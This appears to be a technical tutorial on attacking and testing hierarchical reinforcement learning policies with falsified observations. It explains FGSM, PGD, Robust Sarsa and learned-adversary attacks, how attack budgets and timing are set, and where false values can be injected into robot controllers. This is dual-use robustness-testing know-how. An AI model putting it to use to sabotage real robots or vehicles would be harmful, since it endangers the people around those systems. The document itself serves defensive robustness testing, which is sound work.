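# Adversarial observation attacks on hierarchical reinforcement learning policies: testing and defending each level

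## How layered policies work and what a false observation does to them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level controller chooses a subgoal or skill every so often, and a low-level controller turns that choice into an action at every time step. Both depend on observations such as camera images, distance readings or an estimated position. In an adversarial observation attack, someone tampers with these observations, which can make the agent act badly even though the agent and the world around it are unchanged. The attacker can target the high-level controller, the low-level controller or both.

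### A robot in a corridor

The usual mathematical model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

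In a navigation task from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a simulated four-legged robot starts at (0, 0), one end of a ⊃-shaped corridor, and has to reach the other end at (0, 16). Walls force it to go through (16, 0) and (16, 16). Its state contains the positions and velocities of its body and joints, the time step and the coordinates of the target. Its actions are torques on the joints. The reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the target, and an episode lasts 500 steps. The robot starts 16 units from the target but is 22.6 units away at the first corner, so an agent that maximizes only immediate reward pushes against the nearest wall and stays there.

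A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return from time t is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

and the value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows π from then on. With γ = 0.99, the figure that Nachum and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A value function can thus rate the first corner above the starting point even though the corner's immediate reward is worse. In practice this is hard to learn from scratch. A single-level policy, which maps observations straight to actions, made almost no progress on the navigation tasks, while the two-level method of Nachum and colleagues, which they call HIRO, reached the end of the corridor with a success rate of 0.99.

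### Options and subgoals

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) bases its overview of the field on options. An option is a reusable skill with a rule for the states in which it may start, its own policy, and a termination function β(s) that gives the probability of stopping in state s. Luo's McGill University lecture slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a squirrel with the option "store in drey". The option may start when the squirrel has acorns in its cheek pouches, its policy is to carry them to a nest, and it ends once the acorns are there. In the most common arrangement, the high-level controller picks an option, the option runs until its termination function stops it, and the controller picks again.

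Every part of an option depends on the state, so a false observation can make the option look unavailable, cause wrong actions while it runs, or end it at the wrong moment. The last of these failures cannot occur in a single-level policy, which has no options to end.

Some hierarchical policies behave almost like single-level ones. Nachum and colleagues describe how option-critic, which learns the options and the high-level controller together, tends to end up with an option that stops after every step or one that runs for the whole episode. Attacking the levels of such a policy separately will teach a tester very little, so it is worth logging how long each option lasts before planning any attack.

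The other main design, subgoal-conditioned control, replaces the set of skills with one low-level controller that takes a subgoal as an extra input. It comes from feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1993, where managers set subgoals and workers earn reward for reaching them. FeUdal Networks, a 2017 deep-learning version that Luo also covers, has a manager that outputs a direction of movement and holds it for a fixed number of time steps, called the decision interval, k. In HIRO, the subgoal is a desired change in the robot's own position and posture, and the low-level controller earns an internal reward equal to minus the distance between the state it reached and the state the subgoal specified. When k is 10, a 500-step episode contains 50 high-level choices and 500 low-level actions.

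The designs are closer than the vocabulary suggests. A low-level controller with a subgoal as input is in effect an option that may start anywhere and always ends after k steps. The same notation serves for both:

$$g = \pi_H(o_H), \qquad a = \pi_L(o_L, g)$$

At each decision step, the high-level controller $\pi_H$ receives an observation $o_H$ and passes a subgoal or option g to the low-level controller $\pi_L$. At every time step, $\pi_L$ takes g and its own observation $o_L$ and outputs the action a.

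The contents of $o_H$ and $o_L$ vary between designs. In HIRO, both levels read the same state vector. In feudal designs, the manager sees a coarser summary, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) identifies this abstraction as a major difference between FeUdal Networks and HIRO. In the navigation tasks of *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot trained with a recent two-level policy has 16 lidar-like beams that register hazards, the position of the goal and a record of its own motion. When both levels share one vector, falsifying it attacks both at once. To attack one level alone, a tester has to feed the two controllers separate copies.

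The position estimate is the first input to suspect. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reran HIRO from its published code and found that the method depended critically on knowing the robot's true location and performed poorly with only raw sensor readings. Because that experiment withheld the location rather than falsifying it, it only suggests that a false position would also harm performance.

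For small perturbations, and for subgoals that are continuous quantities, elementary calculus separates the two routes by which a false observation reaches the action:

$$\Delta a \approx \frac{\partial \pi_L}{\partial o_L}\,\delta_L + \frac{\partial \pi_L}{\partial g}\,\frac{\partial \pi_H}{\partial o_H}\,\delta_H$$

The first term is the direct effect of a perturbation $\delta_L$ on the low-level controller. The second is the effect of a perturbation $\delta_H$ on the action through the subgoal. If the low-level controller's action depends only weakly on its subgoal, the second term is small even when the subgoal is badly wrong. When the high level chooses from a discrete set of options instead, $\delta_H$ has no effect until it is large enough to change the choice, and then the agent runs a different skill.

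An error at a decision step can also outlast the observation that caused it. Between decisions, HIRO updates the subgoal by the rule $g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$, which keeps it pointing at the same place as the robot moves. Suppose the robot is at x = 2, a false reading puts it at x = 3, and the subgoal is to move 4 units forward, the same as it would have been without the attack. The robot moves to x = 3, and the next reading is correct. The rule gives 3 + 4 − 3 = 4 units still to go, instead of the correct 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. Because of one false reading, the robot heads for x = 7 instead of x = 6 until the next decision step.

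### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally models this kind of attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The model adds to the ordinary process an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. When the true state is s, the agent receives ν(s), which must lie in B(s), and draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). The next state and the reward still depend on the true state s and the action. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from an inaccurate GPS reading and hits a wall because it is not where the plan assumes.

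In their experiments B(s) contains every observation in which no single number differs from its true value by more than ε, the attacker's budget. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst permitted attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the worst-case value, so the strongest attack on a given policy is well defined, even if nobody can compute it exactly for a large problem. The defender's problem is harder because in some of these processes a randomised policy does better under attack than any deterministic one, and in some no policy is best in every state.

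They also proved a bound on the damage. The largest drop in value is at most α times the largest change that a permitted falsification can make in the policy's action probabilities, where

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

and the change in probabilities is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The bound supplies a reason to train policies whose actions barely move when the observation does. As a guarantee it is weak. With γ = 0.99, α comes to 19,802 times the largest reward, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times that reward. The bound therefore carries information only if the attack moves the action probabilities by about 0.01 or less.

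The model assumes a policy that depends only on the current state, but a layered policy also keeps track of its current subgoal and the number of steps since the last decision. Klissarov and colleagues point out that this kind of step count makes an option non-Markov. The definition still applies if the state includes the subgoal and the step count, and the attacker can alter only the observed part of that state.

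### Why errors accumulate

A wrong action takes an agent to a state it would not otherwise have visited, and its next action has to start from there whether or not the attack continues. If a false position makes the corridor robot turn too early, the robot faces a wall, and a correct reading one step later does not put it back on its route. By contrast, an image classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the compounding of errors along trajectories as the main difference from supervised learning. The constant α also reflects this compounding, since α grows roughly with the square of 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps over which the agent effectively looks ahead.

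Errors do not always compound, because a policy that observes its surroundings at every step can often correct a random one. They build up when an attacker keeps choosing errors that push the policy in the same harmful direction. Zhang and colleagues tested a single-level policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a perturbation budget of 0.075 on normalised observations. Random noise lowered the average reward from 3,168 to 2,915, while their strongest attack, with the same budget, lowered it to 734.

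In a layered policy, the low-level controller corrects towards the current subgoal, even when that subgoal is wrong. Better low-level control then takes the robot to the wrong place more reliably.

This weakness has causes other than oversensitive neural networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a grid world in which the agent's policy contains no network. An attacker can keep the agent from its goal by shifting the observed cell to one of its four neighbours, because neighbouring cells require different moves and the agent chooses its move for the cell it observes rather than the one it occupies.

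### How an attacker computes the perturbation

The simplest recipe comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker needs a loss J that rises as the output gets worse, works out how J changes with each input number, and then moves every number by the full budget in the direction that raises J:

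$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

In a toy example, a robot turns left when the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ is positive and right when it is negative, where the inputs are three distance readings on a scale from 0 to 1. The true readings are (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), so the score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the robot turns left. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.1 lowers the score most by decreasing $x_1$ and $x_3$, which have positive weights, and increasing $x_2$, which has a negative weight. The falsified readings are (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), so the score becomes 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.05 = −0.05 and the robot turns right.

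The score fell by 0.35, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, so many tiny changes that push the score the same way can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why invisibly small perturbations succeed. A policy that reads four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If it were linear, a budget of 0.001 per pixel could shift its score by about 28 times the average absolute weight.

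Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t))\right)$$

where α is now the step size, t counts the attacker's steps while the agent's clock stands still, and Π pulls any number that has left the permitted range back to its edge. In the toy case, with a step size of 0.04, the readings have moved by 0.04 after one step and by 0.08 after two. A third step would take them to 0.12, and the projection returns them to 0.1, exactly where FGSM put them. The two methods agree because the score is linear. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, and small steps can follow it where one large step would overshoot.

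Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that attacks of this type seldom miss a much worse perturbation nearby, though the evidence comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

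To attack a policy, the attacker also has to choose J. If the actions are discrete, the action that the policy rates highest can serve as the correct label, and J measures how far the attack has moved the policy away from it. Continuous actions such as joint torques have no such label. For these, the attacker can use an action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and search for the false observation ŝ that minimizes Q(s, π(ŝ)). The first argument is still the true state s, because the attack changes only what the policy observes. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack had used the false state for both arguments, and that the corrected version did more damage.

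Both FGSM and PGD look for the perturbation that does the most harm at the current step only. An attacker that plans over several steps may do better by steering the agent into a state it cannot recover from, so later work also uses learned adversaries, which are trained by reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return.

### What researchers have tested so far

Huang, Papernot and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration of these attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), according to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for this kind of work. They trained single-level policies for four Atari games with three algorithms and attacked them all with FGSM. In many cases a budget of 0.001, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, cut the average return by half or more.

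A change this small disappears when a computer stores the image at the usual 8 bits per pixel. People therefore can't see it, but the attacker, too, must alter the numbers after that rounding and just before the policy reads them, so a sticker in front of the camera would not work. Huang and colleagues tried white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the policy's parameters and gradients, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a separately trained policy and hopes that it transfers. The black-box attacks usually worked, but less well than the white-box ones.

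Later attacks on single-level policies were stronger. Zhang and colleagues took a Pong policy that won every point, for a score of 21, and made it lose every point, for a score of −21, using ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. Their results also show that a weak attack can make a policy look robust. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, an attack that pushes the action as far as possible from the clean one lowered the average reward only from 4,620 to 4,469. Another attack with the same budget, which first estimates the policy's action values and then drives them down, lowered the average reward to 914.

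*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces observation attacks up to 2024 and concludes that the vulnerability is broad and persistent. There is no good reason to doubt this conclusion for single-level policies.

There is little evidence about how false observations affect learned hierarchies. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the literature from 2021 to 2025 and classifies attacks by whether they alter the state, action, reward or model, but does not separate them by the level of the policy they affect. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the work on safe hierarchical methods quite limited. Its examples concern layered agents that avoid dangerous states, such as one whose upper level plans a safe path while the lower level guards against hazards along the way.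 None involves an attacker who intercepts and alters observations. Research on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment has the same gap. According to the benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026), earlier attacks show that these agents fail but not which component is responsible.

Some of the evidence from single-level policies carries over to hierarchical ones. With its subgoal held fixed, a low-level controller is a single-level policy with one extra input, and FGSM and PGD apply to it unchanged. A high-level controller is also a single-level policy, but its actions are subgoals and it acts once every k steps. It would be surprising if either were more robust than the policies that researchers have already broken. However, experiments on single-level policies cannot show how the two controllers behave together. A capable low-level controller might make up for a poor subgoal, or a new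 subgoal might correct a low-level controller that has gone off course.

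## Deciding what the attacker may change, and by how much

A tester can find out how the two controllers behave together by falsifying the input of one at a time and watching the whole policy. Before the first run, the tester decides which values the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and wants, and how large and frequent the changes may be. The result depends on these rules, so two testers who attack the same policy under different rules can disagree about which level is weaker, even if both measured correctly.

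### Where a false value can enter

A two-level policy offers an attacker four entry points.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Who receives the false value | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor | A reading, before the software copies it to the controllers | Both controllers | The sensor, its driver or its data link |
| High-level observation | The input of the high-level controller alone | High-level controller | A sensor that only this controller uses, or the software after the copies separate |
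| Low-level observation | The input of the low-level controller alone | Low-level controller | A sensor that only this controller uses, or the software after the copies separate |
| Subgoal | The message from the high-level to the low-level controller | Low-level controller | The memory or link between the controllers |

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways an attacker could alter observations, by putting malware in the software that processes a camera's images or by interfering with the wireless link between a robot and its computer. Such an attacker already has access to the software or the network. The paper lists ten observation attacks in a table and marks none as physically applicable.

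The table includes the subgoal, even though the policy produces it, because the low-level controller takes it as an input. The controller computes $a = \pi_L(o_L, g)$, which has a gradient with respect to g, so FGSM and PGD can perturb g just as they can perturb $o_L$. The same g is the high-level controller's action, so tampering with it resembles the attack in Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which altered the actions of single-level policies before they took effect.

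An attacker can spoof a position signal from outside the robot, but usually needs write access to the running program to change a subgoal. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) assumes an attacker who knows the policy fully but can only read the agent's memory, on the grounds that modifying the agent's inner workings is too strong an assumption for realistic settings. An attacker with write access could often overwrite the final action as well, and would have little need to change the subgoal.

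This objection is weaker when the two controllers run on different machines. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes HiRT, in which a large vision-language model runs at a low frequency and guides a faster controller. It also describes π0.5, where one model predicts a subtask in words and then generates the actions. If the slow model runs on a remote computer, an attacker on the network between the two controllers can alter its guidance without touching the robot.

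Deliberately changing the subgoal is a good diagnostic even where no attacker could reach it, because it measures how strongly the low-level controller responds to its instructions. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) makes such controlled interventions, without an attacker, on a staged robot model whose planner outputs waypoints, each with a target configuration, a gripper setting and a duration.

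In some designs, components other than the two controllers also read observations, and the tester has to decide whether each one receives the clean copy or the false one. An option's termination function reads the state at every step, and so does HIRO's subgoal update. A constant position error cancels out of HIRO's update, but an error that lasts one step does not, so the same attack can have different effects depending on which copy the update reads.

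### What the attacker knows

Testers normally own the policy they are testing, so they can start with white-box attacks. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) regard full knowledge as idealized but valuable for safety-critical systems, because it exposes weaknesses that a less informed attacker might miss. White-box attacks also take little computation. Schott and colleagues estimate that FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and PGD tens to hundreds.

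Xiao and colleagues distinguish two ways a black-box attacker can work on a substitute policy instead of the victim. The attacker may have access to the victim's training environment but never query the victim, or may query the victim and train the substitute to imitate its outputs.

A third kind of attacker uses only queries. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) defines a query as presenting an input to the policy and observing the output. The simplest method estimates a gradient by nudging each input number up and down and recording how the output changes, which takes two queries per number. A state vector of 30 numbers therefore needs 60 queries for one gradient. Four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels need 56,448, although Schott and colleagues list other methods that need only hundreds or thousands.

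Queries give an attacker less information about the high level of a hierarchy than about the low level. Each query returns an action but not the subgoal behind it. With a decision interval of 10, the high-level controller also uses only one of every ten observations, and an attacker who cannot return the environment to an earlier state cannot query the same decision twice. Because the high level is hard to probe, a query-only test can make it look more robust than it is.

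An attacker may also know more about one level than another. The planner in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* builds on PaliGemma, a publicly released vision-language model, so an attacker could download it as a substitute for the planner while knowing nothing about the controller that executes the plans. Some high-level controllers are programs rather than neural networks. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a driving agent whose upper level is a structured program that triggers learned manoeuvres. Such a program may have no useful gradient, but an attacker who can read it can look up the thresholds at which its choice changes. To compare levels, the tester should give the attacker the same knowledge of both and treat unequal knowledge as a separate scenario.

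### What the attacker wants

The attacker usually aims to lower the return. In a hierarchy, this has to mean the return from the environment, because a robot that walks accurately to a wrong subgoal still earns the low-level controller's full internal reward.

Other attackers want a particular outcome. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that lures single-level Atari policies to states the attacker chooses. The attack predicts future video frames, plans a sequence of actions that would lead to the target state, and falsifies each frame to induce the next planned action. It succeeded more than 70% of the time. Against a hierarchy, the attacker could target a chosen option or subgoal and leave the low-level controller to select the actions.

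In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that lower return is too generic a target for safety testing. In their example, a robot collects coins in a room that also contains a bomb. An attack that minimizes return keeps the robot away from the coins but may never make it hit the bomb. Their attacker instead learns from human preferences which behaviour to induce, so it does not need the victim's training reward.

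Some attacks raise the return, so a tester who logged only the return would record them as improvements. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) studies agents that must maximize reward while keeping a safety cost under a limit, and proposes an attacker that falsifies observations to increase the reward. This works because the best safe policy already achieves the highest return possible within the limit, so if falsified observations raise its return, it must be breaking the limit.

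Safety tests need a cost log and a stated threshold. For example, the cost limit is 40 in one short-horizon environment of *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a reasonable set of baselines for these tests: random noise, and attacks that maximize either the change in action, the predicted cost or the predicted reward.

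### How large one perturbation may be

The norm determines which changes the budget ε permits. The limit used so far is on the L∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε at once. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes must stay within ε, so a large change to one feature leaves less for the rest. According to *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), image tasks commonly use L∞ and tasks with physical state vectors often use L2.

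The effect of an attack also depends on how its budget is distributed across the inputs. In one example, a simulated four-wheeled robot with a single-level policy strayed a little but reached its goal when the perturbation was spread evenly over its inputs. When the same budget was concentrated on the readings from the front, the robot ran into hazards and never reached its goal.

The choice of norm can allow larger changes at one level than at the other. An L∞ budget of ε on d features allows an L2 change of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the high-level controller reads 4 numbers and the low-level controller reads 100, the same L∞ budget allows L2 changes of up to 2ε at the high level and 10ε at the low level.

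Units cause a more basic problem. A navigation policy may read distances, coordinates and velocities in a single vector, and applying one ε to the raw numbers is an easy mistake. In HIRO's corridor, whose sides are 16 units long, a change of 0.05 in position is about 0.3% of a side. The same 0.05 on a joint angle in radians is nearly 3 degrees. If the high-level controller relies mainly on position and the low-level controller on joint angles, the attack hardly touches the high level, which then looks robust. The remedy is to scale the limit for each feature,

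$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the range of feature i. With ε = 0.05, the attacker may now shift the position by 0.8 units.

Scaling makes features comparable within a task but does not determine how strong the attack should be. On normalised states, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial process, used budgets from 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm. Their definition of the permitted set B(s) suggests that the actual sensor's measurement error is a better starting point. If a position estimate can be wrong by half a metre in ordinary use, a robustness test should cover at least that. Converting every normalised budget back into physical units is also worthwhile, because a feature that hardly varied during training may get a budget too small to matter.

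A tester can avoid choosing ε by searching for the smallest perturbation that produces a given change. Schott and colleagues distinguish this type of attack from attacks that do the most harm within a fixed budget. The search suits a high-level controller with discrete options, since the smallest perturbation that changes the chosen option is well defined. For continuous subgoals or actions, the tester has to set a threshold for what counts as a change.

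### How often the attacker may strike

A limit on how much each observation may change does not restrict how many observations the attacker may falsify. Lin and colleagues explicitly capped that number. Their attacker acted only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another, for example when the ball in Pong was close to the paddle. Across five Atari games, it reduced the reward as much as an attack on every step did, while attacking a quarter as often.

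Another possibility is to limit the total perturbation over a period, so that the attacker can concentrate it on the most important steps. Lee and colleagues compared an attacker that had a separate limit for each step with one that planned ahead and divided a shared total between steps. The second attacker did significantly more damage with the same total. They attacked actions, but a total limit can be set on observations in the same way.

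In a hierarchy, these rules give different results because the two levels read observations at different rates. In a 1,000-step episode where the high-level controller acts every k = 10 steps, attacking all its decisions changes 100 observations, while attacking every low-level step changes 1,000. At ε = 0.05 per observation, the totals are 5 for the high level and 50 for the low level.

The table illustrates possible consequences with invented returns. The return without an attack is 100, and a lower return means a more damaging attack.

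| Accounting rule | High-level attack | Return | Low-level attack | Return | Level that looks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ε, every observation | 100 × 0.05 | 70 | 1,000 × 0.05 | 60 | Low |
| Same ε, same number of observations | 100 × 0.05 | 70 | 100 × 0.05 | 90 | High |
| Same total of 5, every observation | 100 × 0.05 | 70 | 1,000 × 0.005 | 96 | High |
| Same total of 50, every observation | 100 × 0.5 | 20 | 1,000 × 0.05 | 60 | High |

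To match a total of 50 with only 100 observations, as in the last row, the attacker must change features by half their range. Changes that large may be implausible and easy to notice. The comparison also depends on how the tester defines the total. If the tester takes the square root of the sum of squares, the totals at ε = 0.05 are 0.5 and about 1.58, so the low-level attack is only about three times as large as the high-level one instead of ten.

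There are arguments for each rule. An attacker who controls a sensor link can falsify all 1,000 readings, and it seems artificial to forbid this just because the high-level controller reads fewer. A controller that reads less often is also less exposed. But 100 false high-level observations can make the subgoal wrong for all 1,000 steps, while 100 false low-level observations directly affect only 100 actions. A cap on the number of false readings is the natural limit if the attacker mainly wants to avoid detection, but a limit on the total makes more sense if each change uses energy or signal strength.

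The main rule should match the threat, but I would not trust a ranking that holds under only one rule. A tester should test under the rules in at least the first two rows of the table. Here the ranking flips, with the high-level controller more vulnerable per false observation and the low-level controller more vulnerable to an attacker who can falsify every observation.

The figure of 100 decisions also assumes that the high-level controller decides at a fixed interval and ignores the observations in between. If the controller updates a memory at every step, it reads 1,000 observations too. If it chooses options of variable length, an attack that ends options early makes it decide more often, which creates more chances to attack. The tester should log how many observations the controller actually reads and how many decisions it makes.

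When the levels share a sensor, the timing of an attack matters as much as the number of readings it falsifies. *ARB4WM* includes attacks on every n-th frame to represent attackers with limited computation or bandwidth. With n = 10 and k = 10, such an attack falsifies 100 readings wherever it starts, but it hits all 100 high-level decisions if it starts on a decision step and none if it starts one step later. A tester who tries only one starting point could badly misjudge the high level's robustness.

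### Readings that no sensor could produce

An attack algorithm will use any value the rules allow, including values that could never occur. The minimum precaution is to clip each false reading to its valid range. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that plan with a learned visual model of their environment, keeps every falsified pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.

Clipping treats each number separately and misses contradictions between them. Many policies receive a heading as its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change a heading of zero from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), whose squares add up to 0.82. Both numbers are in range, but no heading has that cosine and sine. Similarly, a simple check would catch a position that jumps by several metres while the measured speed stays at zero. HIRO's state vector also contains the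 time step, which comes from the robot's own clock, and an attack on the whole vector will falsify the time step too unless the tester excludes it.

Limits on changes to subgoals need the same care. If the high-level controller can only command movements of up to 10 units, a tampered subgoal of 15 tests how the low-level controller handles a command it never received in training. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to a plausible wrong command.

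It is a mistake to model a sensor attack by falsifying only one controller's copy of a value that both controllers get from the same source. If a robot has a single position estimate, no attack on the sensor can make the high-level controller receive x = 3 while the low-level controller receives x = 2. Feeding them separate copies is still the way to isolate a level, but this diagnoses that controller and does not predict what an attacker at the sensor could achieve.

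For a realistic test, the tester should perturb the raw reading x and let the normal software derive both inputs from it:

$$\tilde o_H = f_H(x + \delta), \qquad \tilde o_L = f_L(x + \delta)$$

Here $f_H$ and $f_L$ are the processing steps applied to each controller's input. Perturbing a heading before the software computes its sine and cosine also avoids the impossible pair above. The two inputs need not change equally. For example, if the high-level controller sees only which one-metre map cell the robot occupies, a false shift of 0.2 metres will often leave its input unchanged while the low-level controller receives the full error.

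## Attacking the low-level controller

An attack on the low-level controller alone falsifies that controller's copy of the observation and leaves everything else the policy reads as it was.

### Setting up the attack

At each time step, the test program gives the high-level controller the true observation and the low-level controller a perturbed one:

$$g = \pi_H(o_H), \qquad a = \pi_L(o_L + \delta,\, g), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\, r_i$$

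The high-level policy passes the subgoal or option g to the low-level controller unaltered. For strict isolation, an option's termination function and HIRO's subgoal update should also receive true observations. A second run that gives them the false observations then shows how much they add to the damage.

Testers can easily overlook that falsifying the robot's position may also move the controller's subgoal. This happens when the subgoal is an offset from the robot's current position, such as "3 metres ahead", and the software computes that offset from the falsified position. The tester should compute the offset from the true position or report the result as an attack on both the observation and the subgoal.

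Even with a clean $o_H$, the high-level controller may choose different subgoals than in an undisturbed run, because the attacked robot ends up in different places and $o_H$ reports them correctly. The test therefore measures the effect of the low-level controller's errors after the high-level controller could correct for them.

### Three objectives for the perturbation

The attacker still has to decide what δ should achieve. The simplest objective is to move the action as far as possible from the clean one. Zhang and colleagues call this the maximal action difference attack. For a controller that draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, the attacker searches the permitted observations $\hat o$ for the one that maximizes

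$$\left(\mu(o_L, g) - \mu(\hat o, g)\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(o_L, g) - \mu(\hat o, g)\right)$$

where μ is the controller's mean action and Σ contains the variances of its actions. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to joints that the controller moves precisely. A shift of 0.2 in a torque with a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 4 to the total, while the same shift with a standard deviation of 0.4 contributes 0.25.

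This attack needs only the policy, but an implementation written from scratch can fail. The difference has its minimum, zero, at the clean observation, so the gradient there is also zero, and FGSM or PGD started from that point never changes the observation. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the gradient steps. Starting from a random point also works.

A large change in action is not always harmful, so the second objective uses a critic, a network that estimates the action-value function Q. The attacker looks for the observation whose resulting action has the lowest estimated value in the true state. If the critic is inaccurate, or if its estimates change erratically when the action changes slightly, its gradient is of no use to the attacker. Some common training algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only V, the value of a state, and not Q.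 Minimizing V over false observations finds the observation that would be worst if it were true, which is not necessarily the one that causes the worst action.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the Robust Sarsa attack, trains a new critic on runs of the finished policy. For each recorded step, the training loss is

$$\left[r + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right]^2 + \lambda \max_{\hat a \in B(a)} \left[Q(s, \hat a) - Q(s, a)\right]^2$$

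The first part makes the critic's estimates agree with the rewards that follow. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes sharp changes in the critic's estimate between an action a and the nearby actions B(a).

In a hierarchy, the tester also has to choose which reward r the critic predicts. The critic left over from training a subgoal-conditioned controller usually predicts the internal reward, so an attack guided by it makes the robot miss its subgoals. To find the errors that hurt the task most, the tester should train a new critic on the environment's reward, with the current subgoal and the number of steps since the last decision as inputs.

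The third option is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* supplied the theory, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* turned it into a practical attack. Because the victim's policy no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker is the agent:

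- Its state is the true state s.
- Its action is a perturbation vector, which the program clips to the budget before adding it to the observation.
- Its reward at each step is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

The attacker runs the victim for a batch of steps, stores each state, perturbation, reward and next state, updates its own network with a standard algorithm such as PPO, and repeats. The attacker's optimal policy is the strongest possible attack on the victim. A trained network only approximates this policy, so a failed attack does not prove that the victim is safe. The method needs many episodes but no gradients from the victim.

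When the adversary attacks the low-level controller, its environment in this construction also includes the high-level controller. The adversary's state should therefore include the current subgoal and the number of steps since the high-level controller's last decision. The adversary can then learn how the high-level controller responds to an error, which neither of the other objectives accounts for.

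The learned-adversary paper compared the methods on single-level PPO policies for four simulated robots. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes, and a lower reward means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Ordinary critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
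| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

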